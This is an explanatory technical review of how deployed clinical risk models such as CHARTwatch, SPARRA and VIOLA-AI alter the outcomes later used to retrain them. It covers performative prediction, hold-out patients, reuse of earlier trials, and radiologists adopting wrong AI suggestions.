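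Vaid and colleagues suggest three ways to reduce these clashes. Hospitals could run fewer models on each patient, although that makes the models less useful. Developers could predict over a shorter period, such as the risk of death within 12 hours instead of three days, but the model would then have fewer deaths to learn from. Vaid and colleagues prefer recalculating every relevant prediction from new measurements after each change in care. This is expensive because somebody has to keep collecting the data. It is much harder outside hospital, where a patient may go months between visits while an old prediction continues to guide long-term treatment.

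## CHARTwatch, a ward warning system studied before retraining

The effective intervention rates in the Mount Sinai simulation were assumptions. Researchers in Toronto have tried to estimate that rate for CHARTwatch, a working system, to help St. Michael's Hospital decide whether to retrain it. The team included George-Alexandru Adam and Anna Goldenberg, who had worked on the simulations of false alarms in intensive care.

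### From risk score to bedside

CHARTwatch covers the hospital's general internal medicine ward, which has 78 beds and about 4,000 admissions a year. Every hour, the system uses each patient's age, sex, blood tests and vital signs to estimate their risk of dying in hospital or moving to intensive care (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022, *From compute to care*). The developers built the model from admissions between 2011 and 2019 and began running it without sending alerts in November 2019. COVID-19 delayed the launch. Two of the ward's seven medical teams began using the system in August 2020, and it was fully running by 20 October.

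When a patient becomes high risk, the system pages the doctors and the charge nurse. Staff should then measure the patient's vital signs every four hours, the highest routine frequency on the ward. Charge nurses also get a list of risk levels twice a day so they can assign high-risk patients to more experienced nurses. The palliative care team gets a daily list of new high-risk patients and asks the patients' doctors whether a consultation would help. Staff took enough vital-sign measurements after an average of 65% of alerts in the first months and 74% by the winter of 2021–22.

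This response can change the model's predictors as well as its labels. The predictors include whether staff measured a vital sign in each six-hour window and how long ago they last did so. Frequent measurement in the old records probably often meant that a nurse was worried, but in the new records it may only mean that CHARTwatch sent an alert.

Staff also decide some of the outcomes the developers trained the model on, including transfers to intensive care, to palliative care and to a four-bed unit for sicker patients. If an alert prompts an unnecessary transfer, that transfer is recorded as an outcome and makes the false alarm look correct, even if the patient comes to no harm.

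Pou-Prom and colleagues compared how well the model predicted death or transfer to intensive care during the silent period and once it was in use.

| Measure | Silent, January–May 2020 | In use, August 2020–March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.786 | 0.759 |
| Sensitivity of the high-risk category | 48.0% | 56.5% |
| Share of alerted patients with the outcome | 17.2% | 25.7% |

Averted outcomes should lower the last two figures, but both rose. Transfers prompted by alerts could explain the rise, but so could the first wave of COVID-19, which disrupted the hospital during the silent months. When the researchers also counted step-up and palliative transfers, sensitivity rose only from 53.0% to 55.9%, and the share of alerted patients with an outcome fell from 30.6% to 27.2%. The sensitivity test that Adam and colleagues proposed would be hard to interpret on this ward.

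### Deaths before and after deployment

Verma, Stukel and colleagues (2024) evaluated CHARTwatch in the *Canadian Medical Association Journal*. They compared patients admitted to the general medicine ward between November 2020 and June 2022 with those admitted between November 2016 and June 2020, weighting the two groups to make their recorded characteristics similar. They made the same comparison for cardiology, respirology and nephrology patients, whose clinicians got no alerts. The study covered 13,649 admissions to general medicine and 8,470 to the three specialties. For patients whose clinicians got no alerts, they calculated afterwards which of them would have triggered one.

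| Patients | Non-palliative deaths before | Non-palliative deaths after | Adjusted relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General medicine, all | 2.1% | 1.6% | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) |
| General medicine, high risk | 10.3% | 7.1% | 0.69 (0.46–1.02) |
| Specialties, all | 2.1% | 1.9% | 0.89 (0.63–1.28) |
| Specialties, high risk | 10.6% | 10.4% | 0.98 (0.60–1.59) |

*CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024), an announcement by the hospital network Unity Health Toronto, refers to the 26% reduction in the first row. But a comparison of one ward before and after 2020 also includes the effects of everything else that changed there. The difference-in-differences analysis is a better test because it compares the change in general medicine with the change in the specialties. It gave a relative risk of 0.79 (confidence interval 0.50 to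 1.24), so the data are compatible with anything from half as many deaths to about a quarter more.

The SGEM (2024), a podcast that appraises emergency medicine research, pointed out that the absolute difference was only half a percentage point and that unmeasured differences between the groups could explain it. It calculated a fragility index of 7, meaning that the main result would not have been statistically significant if seven patients had had different outcomes. Four of the study's authors co-invented CHARTwatch and may acquire minority interests in Signal1, the start-up that bought it. The podcast's guest, who leads the commercialisation of AI at Unity Health, also had a conflict of interest.

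Another doubt is that the study counted only non-palliative deaths, while CHARTwatch prompts palliative consultations. If an alert led doctors to arrange palliative care sooner for a dying patient, that death might go uncounted even though the alert had not prolonged the patient's life.

These doubts matter for retraining because each averted death is a contaminated label. If the alerts caused the whole fall in deaths among high-risk patients, they prevented about 3.2 of every 10.3 deaths, an effective intervention rate of 31% for death. The confidence interval for that group runs from no benefit to a rate of 54%, which is too wide for a developer to estimate how contaminated the records are.

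### Asking clinicians about 100 alerts

To estimate the rate more directly, Colacci and colleagues surveyed clinicians in real time about 100 consecutive alerts and reviewed the patients' charts. Clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34. The survey asked what they did next, such as assessing the patient, ordering tests or starting treatment. The chart review looked for urgent tests, urgent medication and heart or breathing support. Clinicians who agreed with an alert were more likely to act.

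An alert the clinician expected presumably changes little, because the clinician was already concerned, and a clinician who disagrees with an alert has less reason to change treatment. The 30 alerts that clinicians agreed with are therefore the most likely to have prevented an outcome, though some of those patients would have recovered without the alert and others deteriorated despite it. An alert the clinician disagreed with could still help, because nurses may take more measurements and notice something the doctor missed.

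A survey and a chart can show what staff did after an alert, but someone still has to judge what would have happened without it. Colacci concluded that, of the simulated effective intervention rates, 10% was closest to what the team had observed. A rough calculation suggests that a few cases may change this estimate substantially. If 26 of 100 alerts preceded a death or intensive care transfer, as in the earlier deployment data, a 10% rate means that about three of the other alerts averted one (3 out of 29). If reviewers had judged that only one outcome was averted, the rate would have been 4%, and if they had judged that six were, it would have been 19%. Even if all three judgements were right, the 95% confidence interval for 3 out of 29 runs from about 2% to 27%.

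The sample of 100 consecutive alerts would also have covered less than six weeks at the average of 2.6 alerts a day that Pou-Prom and colleagues reported. New resident doctors get CHARTwatch training every month, so the answers may reflect the habits of only a couple of groups of residents.

A rate of 10% is much lower than the 31% that the fall in deaths would imply. Some of that fall may have had other causes. The survey may also have missed benefits that a doctor would not connect with an alert, such as the patient getting a more experienced nurse. But both figures could be right, because they may describe different outcomes. If an alert gets a patient to intensive care in time to save their life, the patient still counts as having deteriorated. Their label stays correct for a model that predicts "death or intensive care", but not for one that predicts only death. The combined outcome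 may therefore protect CHARTwatch from some of the contamination that would affect a mortality-only model.

### Small losses that add up

The researchers then simulated retraining with different effective intervention rates, sensitivities, types of model and retraining schedules. For CHARTwatch, they estimated an AUC loss of less than 2% at any one retraining, but found that the losses add up over successive retrainings. If each of five retrainings reduced the AUC by the full 2%, it would fall from 0.76 to 0.69, compared with 0.74 if each reduced it by 0.5%.

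This is much milder than the result from Vaid and colleagues, whose mortality model lost 9.5% of its AUC after one retraining even though it averted fewer outcomes. The share of events that are averted, and so disappear from the record, is the effective intervention rate multiplied by the model's sensitivity.

| Simulation | Effective intervention rate | Sensitivity | Events averted per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
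| Mount Sinai, lowest rate | 5% | 90% | 45 |
| Colacci, closest to CHARTwatch | 10% | 70% | 70 |
| Colacci, higher rates | 30% and 50% | 70% | 210 and 350 |
| Colacci, varying sensitivity | 35% | 25%, 50% and 75% | 88, 175 and 263 |

The 70% sensitivity in the second row is higher than the 56.5% Pou-Prom and colleagues measured on the ward. At 56.5%, alerts would avert about 57 events per 1,000, still more than in the Mount Sinai run.

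The most likely explanation is that Vaid and colleagues added deaths from neglect among low-scoring patients. Colacci did not vary neglect, and averting outcomes at a low rate barely changes the ranking.

Suppose a system flags everyone with a risk above 20%, and alerts prevent one in ten of the events among them. A group with a true risk of 40% then has a recorded risk of 36%, which still ranks above everyone who was not flagged. Only groups close to the threshold change order. For example, a flagged group at 21% falls to 18.9%, just below an unflagged group at 19%. If alerts prevented half the events, a group at 39% would fall to 19.5%, and much more of the ranking would change. A loss of under 2% is therefore plausible when alerts prevent 10% of events.

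The two studies also differ in their patients and models, so neglect may not explain the whole gap. Retraining can do harm even when the AUC falls only slightly. In the example, the retrained model underestimates the risk of every flagged group by a tenth, which barely changes the AUC. But if the hospital keeps its threshold at 20%, patients with a true risk between 20% and about 22% stop getting alerts.

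St. Michael's would have to weigh these losses against what newer data could add. In the emergency triage study described earlier, retraining without contamination raised the AUC by about 2%, roughly what CHARTwatch would lose, at most, from one contaminated retraining. Nobody has measured the gain and the loss together on this ward, because the retraining was simulated. The data for a real retraining would also reflect the changed measurement habits and the transfers that alerts prompted.

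### Removing alerted patients who had no event

The cleaning method that Colacci tentatively favoured removes every patient who triggered an alert but did not have the outcome. This includes every patient whose outcome was averted after an alert.

But nearly all the other flagged patients who don't deteriorate are false alarms, and their labels are correct. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 would deteriorate without the system. The system flags 70 of them, and alerts prevent deterioration in seven. It also flags 170 patients who would have been fine anyway.

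| Group | Patients | Events in the record | Patients removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would deteriorate, flagged | 70 | 63 | 7 |
| Would deteriorate, not flagged | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Would not deteriorate, flagged | 170 | 0 | 170 |
| Would not deteriorate, not flagged | 730 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 93 | 177 |

The developers discard 170 correct labels to remove seven wrong ones. All 63 flagged patients who remain had the outcome, so patients of this kind now appear certain to deteriorate. The true risk in the flagged group is 29% (70 of 240). The estimate from the contaminated records was 26% (63 of 240), so the cleaning increases the error from three percentage points to 71.

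If the developers add records from 1,000 similar patients from before deployment, the event rate for the flagged kind of patient falls to 44% (133 events among 303 records), which is still far too high. At a fixed threshold, inflated risk estimates would lead to more alerts, and the next round of cleaning would remove the additional false alarms too. The result could resemble the rising false positive rates in the Toronto simulations, although here nobody has recorded a false event.

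Comparing AUCs could easily miss the problem. Flagged patients still rank above unflagged ones after the cleaning, so the AUC may stay about the same or even improve while the predicted risks become useless. Checking calibration on patients whose clinicians got no alerts would reveal the problem. The specialty patients in Verma and colleagues' study could serve for this check, although heart patients may have different risks from general ward patients.

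Dropping every flagged patient, as in the Toronto simulations, avoids this particular bias. It would leave 30 events among 760 patients, which is the correct risk for unflagged patients. Colacci's version also keeps the new events among flagged patients, but selecting those patients by their outcome distorts the risk.

If the hospital knew the effective intervention rate, it could keep every patient and reweight the records instead. At a rate of 10%, the 63 recorded events among flagged patients represent 70, so each patient with an event would count as 1.11 patients. The 177 flagged patients without an event would together count as 170, which brings the risk back to 29%. The correction works for individual predictions only if the rate is right for each kind of patient, and 100 alerts are far too few to estimate the rate separately for sepsis, heart failure and the other conditions on a general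 medical ward.

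## Replacing Scotland's emergency admission score while doctors use it

The CHARTwatch researchers simulated retraining, while researchers in Scotland trained an actual replacement for a score that general practitioners (GPs) had been able to see for years. They knew GPs might have prevented some of the admissions the old score predicted, but they could not measure how many.

SPARRA (Scottish Patients At Risk of Readmission and Admission) estimates a person's percentage chance of an emergency hospital admission in the next 12 months, according to NHS Scotland's *What is SPARRA?* Public Health Scotland calculates the scores every month for about 80% of residents. GPs can look up their patients' scores and try to keep high-risk patients out of hospital, for example by following them up more closely.

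Version 3 came into use in 2012, and its coefficients stayed the same for a decade. It consists of four logistic regressions, one each for frail older people, people with long-term conditions, younger users of emergency departments, and children. Anyone who belongs to more than one group gets the highest of their scores.

Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) describe version 4 of the score in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*. It combines several machine-learning models, which they trained on the records of 4.8 million residents from 2013 to 2018 to predict an emergency admission or a death within a year. They included deaths because dying at home without going to hospital would otherwise have counted as a good outcome in training.

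Version 4 had an AUC of 0.799, compared with 0.781 for version 3. This small gain affects many people because the score is national. The 50,000 people ranked highest by version 4 included about 4,000 more who went on to have an emergency admission or die than the 50,000 ranked highest by version 3.

### Training on records made under version 3

GPs could see version 3's scores throughout the years that supplied version 4's training data. If a GP prevented an admission by acting on a score, the data recorded only that the patient was not admitted. If version 4 simply replaced version 3, it would score the patients GPs had helped too low, and GPs might stop the follow-up that had kept those patients out of hospital.

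The size of this error is unknown. Version 3 was available across Scotland, so the SPARRA team could not observe how the health service would have performed without it. Earlier versions covered less than 30% of the population, so the team treated version 3's own training data as free of the problem. The effect on version 4 may be small, since GPs need approval to see the scores and time to act on them.

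The same problem affects the comparison between the two versions. If a GP responds to a high version 3 score and prevents an admission, the record makes version 3 look wrong. Version 4 learned from such records and gives similar patients lower scores, so it looks more accurate. Some of the 4,000 additional patients may therefore reflect GPs' success with version 3 rather than better prediction, although version 4's more flexible methods probably account for much of the gain.

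The team also trained a model on data up to May 2014 and tested it on patients up to May 2017. Its performance did not decline significantly, which suggests that Scotland does not need to retrain the score every year. But version 3 was in use the whole time, so the test could not show what would happen once GPs stopped seeing its scores.

### Giving GPs the higher score

Version 4 estimates the risk that remains after GPs have responded to version 3. Ideally, GPs would act on version 3's score, then check version 4's and decide whether to do more. The SPARRA team considered this impractical and proposed giving GPs only the higher of the two scores. If version 4 has learned too low a risk for patients whom GPs helped, GPs would still see version 3's estimate when it is higher. In the team's tests, the combined score had a slightly lower AUC and slightly worse calibration than version 4 alone.

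The proposal prevents the more dangerous error, but it can't distinguish a risk that GPs reduced in response to the score from one that fell for other reasons. Suppose version 3 gives two groups of patients a score of 40% and version 4 gives both 20%. GPs halved the first group's risk by acting on version 3, while the second group's risk halved because of a new drug that all of them now take. Both groups get a combined score of 40%, which is correct for the first group but double the true risk for the second. GPs would then spend some of their limited time on the wrong patients.

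Taking the higher of the two scores also makes the next update harder. A fifth version would be trained on records in which GPs had acted on the combined score, so Public Health Scotland would presumably have to keep versions 3 and 4 running and take the highest of three scores. The combined score can never fall below version 3's estimate, however much treatment improves.

The paper does not report that Public Health Scotland adopted the proposal. The Vallejos Group's *Predicting emergency admissions in Scotland*, an undated project page from part of the team, says the agency will soon deploy version 4, "replacing SPARRAv3", and does not mention a combined score.

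### An example of repeated retraining

The general theory of this problem comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020). It calls the usual way of updating repeated risk minimisation: developers find the model that best fits the latest data, deploy it, collect new data and start again. In the notation introduced earlier, where *D(θ)* is the distribution of patients and outcomes under a model with parameters *θ*, each update chooses

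*θ*<sub>t+1</sub> = the *θ* that minimises E[ℓ(*z*; *θ*)], with *z* drawn from *D(θ*<sub>t</sub>*)*.

The new model is the best one for the world under the old model, *θ*<sub>t</sub>, but deploying it changes that world again.

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) studied how what they call naive updating affects a risk score in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. All six authors also worked on SPARRA version 4. In naive updating, developers fit a new score to recent records and replace the old one without allowing for the treatment that the old score prompted. They compare this to judging the risk of influenza after a mass vaccination campaign, when the risk looks low and so vaccination seems unnecessary.

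In an invented example, a model scores 1,000 similar patients a year, each with a 40% risk of an emergency admission. Treatment halves the risk, and doctors treat everyone with a score of at least 25%. The developers retrain the model every year on the previous year's records, and it fits those records perfectly.

| Year | Score | Treatment | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No | 400 |
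| 1 | 40% | Yes | 200 |
| 2 | 20% | No | 400 |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 200 |
| 4 | 20% | No | 400 |

In year 1, the model correctly predicts a 40% risk without treatment, and doctors treat everyone, which lowers the risk to 20%. The next version learns this lower risk, so doctors withdraw treatment and the risk returns to 40%. The score keeps alternating and mispredicts the outcome every year, although each version is perfectly accurate on its training data. From year 1 on, admissions average 300 a year, compared with 200 if doctors had kept using the first model.

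Keeping older records helps but doesn't solve the problem. If the developers train each version on the last two years of data, doctors treat the patients in two years out of three, and admissions average 267 a year. If they keep all the records, in the long run doctors treat the patients in three years out of four, and admissions average 250 a year.

### When the scores settle

The scores alternate in this example because doctors treat everyone above the threshold and no one below it. They can settle if doctors respond more gradually. Suppose doctors treat all the patients at a score of 40%, half of them at 20%, and other shares in proportion. If the current score is *ρ*, the risk after treatment is

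*h(ρ)* = 40% − *ρ*/2,

and this becomes the next score. Starting from 40%, the scores are 20%, 30%, 25%, 27.5% and so on, moving above and below 26.7% by smaller and smaller amounts.

A steeper response prevents this. If doctors treat no one scored at 20%, everyone scored at 40%, and an evenly rising share in between, then *h(ρ)* = 60% − *ρ* in that range, and the scores again alternate between 40% and 20%.

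Liley and colleagues proved a general version of this result. They assumed that each update uses only the latest data and fits it perfectly, that nothing else changes, and that a higher score always leads to more treatment. Under these assumptions, exactly one score reproduces itself. If the slope of *h* at that score is −1 or steeper, the scores end up oscillating between two values unless they start at exactly that score. If the slope stays shallower than −1 over the relevant range, the scores settle. The slope depends on how sharply doctors change treatment when the score changes and how much treatment changes the risk, so a very effective treatment makes oscillation more likely.

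The proof also assumes that doctors respond smoothly, so it does not cover a hard threshold like the one in the first example. *Performative Prediction* contains a similar case where retraining has no stable point and alternates between 1 and 0 indefinitely.

The corresponding theorem in *Performative Prediction* covers many kinds of model. As *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, explains, retraining converges to a single stable point if

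ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how much the data change when the model changes. γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best model, and β measures how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the data or the parameters change. The guarantee requires all of these conditions to hold. The condition on ε is hard to check in a hospital, because estimating ε would mean observing how clinicians and patients respond to different models.

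Developers can extend the guarantee to slightly more cases by also training on older data. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves that with data from the last two models, instead of only the latest, the guarantee holds even if the data is up to a third more sensitive to the model. With data from more than five models, the proof covers fewer cases than with the latest model's data alone. This limit is specific to that guarantee, since adding more data kept improving results in the invented example.

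### A stable score can still be a bad one

In the example with the gradual response, the score settles at 26.7% and matches the records exactly, so a calibration check would show no problem. But doctors now treat only two-thirds of the patients, and 267 of every 1,000 are admitted. If the score had stayed at the untreated risk of 40%, doctors would have treated everyone and 200 would have been admitted.

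Liley and colleagues give an example in which a stable score allocates treatment poorly even when the budget is fixed. Half the patients are at high risk and half at low risk. With the stable score, the average risk after treatment is 42.8%. A cruder score that directs the same budget entirely to the high-risk half lowers it to 42.3%. The difference is small, but it shows that convergence does not guarantee the best outcome for patients.

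Convergence does not guarantee accurate predictions either. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) contains an example in which the stable point has the highest performative risk of any model when ε is more than half of γ/β. Retraining still converges for ε up to γ/β, so a developer could meet the condition for convergence and end up with the worst available model.

Naive updating can also make a better modelling method look worse. In a simulation by Liley and colleagues, a crude first model that gave only two scores was off by an average of 12.4 percentage points. A logistic regression would have been off by 5.6 points if nobody had acted on the scores, but it was off by 19.7 points when trained on records made after clinicians had responded to the crude model. A hospital might conclude that the crude model was better and keep it.

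### Clean labels from hold-out patients

Liley and colleagues recommend that, where possible, developers measure patients again after treatment and model the treatment's effect, which could support prediction under interventions. Another option is to specify in advance what clinicians do at each score. Neither suits a score like SPARRA, because GPs decide for themselves how to respond, and a record of a treatment doesn't show whether the score prompted it.

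For such cases they suggest hold-out patients, a random group whose clinicians don't see a score. These patients get the care they would have had without the model, so the score doesn't contaminate their labels, and developers train the next version on their records. In the first example, suppose the hospital holds out 50 of the 1,000 patients and treats the rest. About 20 of the 50 have an admission, so the next model estimates the risk at roughly 40% and treatment continues. The hospital then has about 210 admissions a year, compared with an average of 300 under naive updating. Developers can also use the hold-out records to check whether the current score is still accurate.

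In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) develop the idea in detail. They emphasise that developers must choose the hold-out patients before anyone sees their scores. Patients who had a score but no treatment are not a substitute, because clinicians may have had reasons for leaving them untreated. They also prefer to hold patients out towards the end of a model's period of use, so that the records are recent when developers train the next version.

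They compare hold-out patients with naive updating and with never updating, measuring how much benefit patients lose under each strategy because the score is imperfect or missing. In their simulation, the loss from never updating grew over time as patients' risks changed. Naive updating increased the loss so sharply that retraining this way was worse than keeping the old model. With hold-out patients, the loss stayed low except for a spike whenever patients went without a score.

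They also prove that the total cost of the hold-out strategy can grow as slowly as *N*<sup>2/3</sup>, where *N* is the number of patients, while the cost of the other two strategies grows at least in proportion to *N*. If a health service had 1,000 times as many patients, its costs would grow about 100-fold with hold-out patients and at least 1,000-fold without them. To achieve the slower growth, the service must update the score more often as it gets larger. The proof also assumes that patients' underlying risks keep changing and that the harm done by a score depends on its squared error. If doctors treated only patients above a fixed risk threshold, though, a large error could be harmless when it left the patient on the same side of the threshold.

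### How many patients to hold out

The next model will be inaccurate if the hold-out group is too small, but a group that is too large leaves more patients than necessary without the benefit of a score. The next table shows this for the invented example, where each hold-out patient's risk of admission is 20 percentage points higher than a treated patient's. If fewer than 25% of the hold-out patients are admitted, the retrained model's score falls below the threshold and doctors wrongly stop treating the next 1,000 patients, which causes 200 extra admissions.

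| Hold-out patients | Extra admissions among them | Chance of wrongly stopping treatment | Expected extra admissions next year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 17% | 33 | 35 |
| 50 | 10 | 1.3% | 3 | 13 |
| 100 | 20 | Under 0.1% | About 0 | 20 |

Of these three sizes, 50 is the best. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the general trade-off as

ℓ(*n*) = *k*₁*n* + *k*₂(*n*)(*N* − *n*),

where ℓ now means the total cost, *n* is the number of hold-out patients and *N* is the total number of patients, including those the next model will score. *k*₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score. *k*₂(*n*) is the average cost for a patient with a score from a model trained on *n* records, which falls as *n* grows, but by less and less. At the best size, the harm of holding out one more patient equals the combined benefit of that patient's record to everyone the next model will score.

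They apply the formula to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition with high blood pressure in pregnancy. Aspirin makes pre-eclampsia less likely but has risks of its own, so doctors use a score called ASPRE to decide who should take it. The researchers assume a population of 5 million with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a new version of the score every five years, so *N* is 400,000. They also assume that the 10% of women with the highest estimated risk of pre-eclampsia take aspirin.

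Their simpler method, which assumes a particular shape for *k*₂(*n*), gives a best hold-out size of 10,271 women, with a 90% confidence interval of 8,103 to 12,438. A more flexible method gives 13,313. Both sizes are about 3% of all the women, and they lead to almost the same expected number of pre-eclampsia cases, 8,172 and 8,164. The researchers recommend erring towards a larger group, because outcomes can worsen faster when the group is too small than when it is too large. The best size grows roughly with the square root of *N*, so a population 100 times larger would need about ten times as many hold-out patients.

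By a rough estimate from the published figures, the 10,271 hold-out women would have between 17 and 32 more cases of pre-eclampsia than if they had been scored. The paper gives the rate without a score as 2.35% in one place and 2.2% in another, and the total of 8,172 cases implies a rate of about 2.04% with a score.

The researchers did not have the ASPRE data, so for these numbers they used artificial data to estimate how quickly the score improves with more records. The cost formula also appears to contain an error. According to the text, aspirin reduces the risk to 63% of its untreated level, but the printed formula multiplies the risk by 0.37. That would overstate the benefit of aspirin and so the harm of going without a score. The error should affect the best hold-out size less, because it also exaggerates the value of a better model.

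Hold-out labels are clean only if clinicians treat hold-out patients as they would have without the model. A GP who has used SPARRA for years may have learned which patients tend to score highly and may follow them up even without a score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest assigning some clinicians only to hold-out patients, where this is ethically acceptable. For SPARRA, that could mean withholding scores from whole practices for at least a year, because the label covers 12 months. GPs at those practices would still remember what they had learned from version 3.

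### Is it fair to withhold a score?

The obvious objection is that hold-out patients may be harmed for the benefit of others. A woman whose doctor doesn't see her ASPRE score is more likely to miss out on aspirin during pregnancy, and the improved model will come too late to help her.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that having no hold-out group also harms patients. If the developers retrain on contaminated labels or stop updating, every future patient gets a less accurate score. A hold-out group limits the harm to a small number of people. The researchers concede that in some settings leaving even one patient without a score would be unacceptable, and that clinicians there will have to use a less accurate one. Withholding the score is easier to justify when the condition is not life-threatening and ordinary care usually detects it, as with tooth decay.

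This is a strong argument about total harm, but it does not show whether the arrangement is fair. The formula gives a case of pre-eclampsia in the hold-out group the same weight as a case prevented five years later, although the women who bear the risk are not the ones who benefit. The Vallejos Group's page describes separate work on the ethics of hold-out sets, which considers justice, informed consent and clinical equipoise (genuine uncertainty about which option is better for patients).

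Withholding a score is much easier to defend when nobody knows whether it helps patients (equipoise) than when trials have shown that it does. Many hospitals use prediction models based on their accuracy alone. The SPARRA team notes that any benefit from the score depends on GPs using it and having timely care to offer, and that its real-world effectiveness is complex to evaluate. As Liley and colleagues point out, a random hold-out group resembles a clinical trial, so it could show whether the score helps patients while also providing labels for the next version.

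### Reusing an earlier trial

Hold-out records help developers train a new model, but the hospital also needs to know whether using it will benefit patients. Running a new randomised trial for every update would be slow and expensive. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) sets out conditions under which researchers can use data from an earlier trial to estimate, or at least bound, the effect of a new model that was not in the trial.

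They allow for two difficulties. The first is that predictions are often deterministic, so a model always gives the same output for the same patient data. If the old model never flagged a certain kind of patient, the trial has no data on what happens when clinicians get an alert about such patients. The second is that a model's effect depends on how much its users trust it.

A simplified example, which is not from the paper, shows how an earlier trial can put bounds on the effect of a new model. Suppose 12% of patients had a bad outcome in the trial group whose clinicians had no model, and 10% did in the group whose clinicians had the old model. The new model gives the same output as the old one for 98% of patients, and 10% of these patients had a bad outcome with the old model. If clinicians respond to these outputs as before, these patients contribute 9.8 percentage points to the new model's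 overall rate. The trial doesn't show how the other 2% would do with the new model, so they could add anything from 0 to 2 points. The overall rate would therefore be between 9.8% and 11.8%, which is below the 12% rate without a model.

If the models disagreed about 10% of patients instead, the same calculation would give a range of 9% to 19%, and the hospital couldn't tell whether the new model helped or harmed. A trial that randomised clinicians to several different models would provide data on more of the outputs a later version might give. Chen and Oberst also recommend ways to design a first trial so that it is as useful as possible for assessing later versions.

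The calculation fails if clinicians' trust changes between versions. If the new model raises more false alarms, clinicians may start ignoring its alerts, including correct ones they would have acted on from the old model. Patients could then do worse even when the two models agree. Researchers therefore need an assumption about how trust changes, for instance that clinicians respond at least as well to a more accurate model. A contaminated test set can make that assumption look safe when it isn't.

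The control group from such a trial also serves as a hold-out group, so developers could train the next version on its records, at least until patients and treatments have changed too much. If every GP practice receives the score at once, there is no hold-out group.

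## Scans and slides labelled by readers who saw the AI's answer

In imaging and pathology, the label is usually a reader's judgement, so developers can get labels free of the AI's influence without hold-out patients. The scan or slide stays in the archive, and a second reader can label it months later without seeing the AI's answer. This makes labels copied from the AI easier to correct than labels affected by averted outcomes, as long as the second reader gets the case right.

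### How a reading becomes a label

When a hospital uses AI on scans, the software marks suspected findings, and a radiologist accepts, edits or rejects each mark before signing a report. The signed report enters the archive with the images. Developers take training labels from these reports or from the outlines that radiologists corrected. An accepted finding looks the same in the archive whether the radiologist studied the area carefully or just agreed with the AI. If both the AI and the radiologist miss a small bleed, the archived report looks like any other normal report.

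Hasanzadeh and colleagues (2025) use the term "feedback loop bias" for cases where clinicians consistently adopt inaccurate AI recommendations and the labels are then "captured and reinforced by future training cycles" (quoted in O'Hanlon 2026, *The Self-Fulfilling Algorithm*). This definition covers copied labels but not averted outcomes or self-confirming errors. O'Hanlon, a hospital librarian, warns that an error that enters the evidence this way will look like consensus. She also cites an argument by Toro-Tobon and colleagues that radiologists risk liability whether they override a correct AI finding or defer to a wrong one. Reporting an AI error also adds work to a busy shift. Readers therefore have little incentive to make the corrections that retraining depends on.

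### Retraining on radiologists' corrections in Oslo

*Examining Deployment and Refinement of the VIOLA-AI Intracranial Hemorrhage Model* (Liu, Nesvold and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that retrained a model on such corrections. The model, VIOLA-AI, checks CT scans for bleeding inside the skull and runs on NeoMedSys, a platform developed at Oslo University Hospital. Between June and August 2024, two sites did urgent head scans on 2,167 patients to check for a bleed. Staff sent scans to the platform, which returned a result to the hospital's image archive in about three minutes. The result was an outline of the bleed with its volume, or a green circle if the model found none.

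Radiologists could then open a scan on the platform, mark a false alarm or a missed bleed, and redraw the outline. The developers added 40 scans with corrected outlines to the training data and fine-tuned version 2 of the model to produce version 3.

This is the platform mentioned earlier from *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*. The guide objects to unsupervised retraining because the model may start to behave in ways that nobody has validated. In Oslo, radiologists checked the process by correcting the outlines, and the developers checked it by testing each version on 220 hold-out scans before release. The 70 scans with bleeds in that test came from a public dataset and from local records collected outside the platform, so VIOLA-AI's answers probably did not influence their labels.

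| Test | Measure | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans from clinical use | Sensitivity | 83.1% | 90.3% |
| | Specificity | 88.7% | 89.3% |
| | AUC | 0.913 | 0.949 |
| Hold-out scans | Sensitivity | 98.6% | 100% |
| | Specificity | 94.0% | 90.0% |
| | AUC | 0.984 | 0.994 |

The improvement that Liu and colleagues attribute to radiologists' feedback may have come from testing version 3 on scans used to train it. Radiology reports confirmed 154 bleeds during the three months, and the clinical test also contained 154 bleeds. Unless the 40 training scans came from outside that period, they were also in the test. Sensitivity rose by the equivalent of 11 bleeds, so those scans could account for the whole gain. On the hold-out scans, version 3 found one more bleed than version 2.

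Specificity is also hard to interpret. Both tests used the same 150 scans without a bleed, so each version should have had the same specificity in both, but version 2 had 88.7% in one and 94.0% in the other. Different thresholds might explain this. The developers had also picked these scans because earlier versions tended to raise false alarms on them, which puts those versions at a disadvantage.

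The reference answers for the clinical scans came from the signed reports. Radiologists signed these 35 minutes after the scan on average, when VIOLA-AI's result had usually been in the archive for about half an hour. If a radiologist saw a green circle, meaning the AI had found no bleed, and also missed the bleed, it would not be among the 154 bleeds in the reference answers, and the AI's measured sensitivity would be too high. The AI's output carried a notice in Norwegian that it was not approved for clinical use, which may have made radiologists more sceptical of it.

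### How often readers adopt a wrong suggestion

Researchers often plant wrong answers among the AI's suggestions to measure automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues did this in 2023 with mammograms, which readers had to classify on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, reports that readers chose the right category about 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, accuracy was 19.8% for inexperienced readers, 24.8% for moderately experienced readers and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

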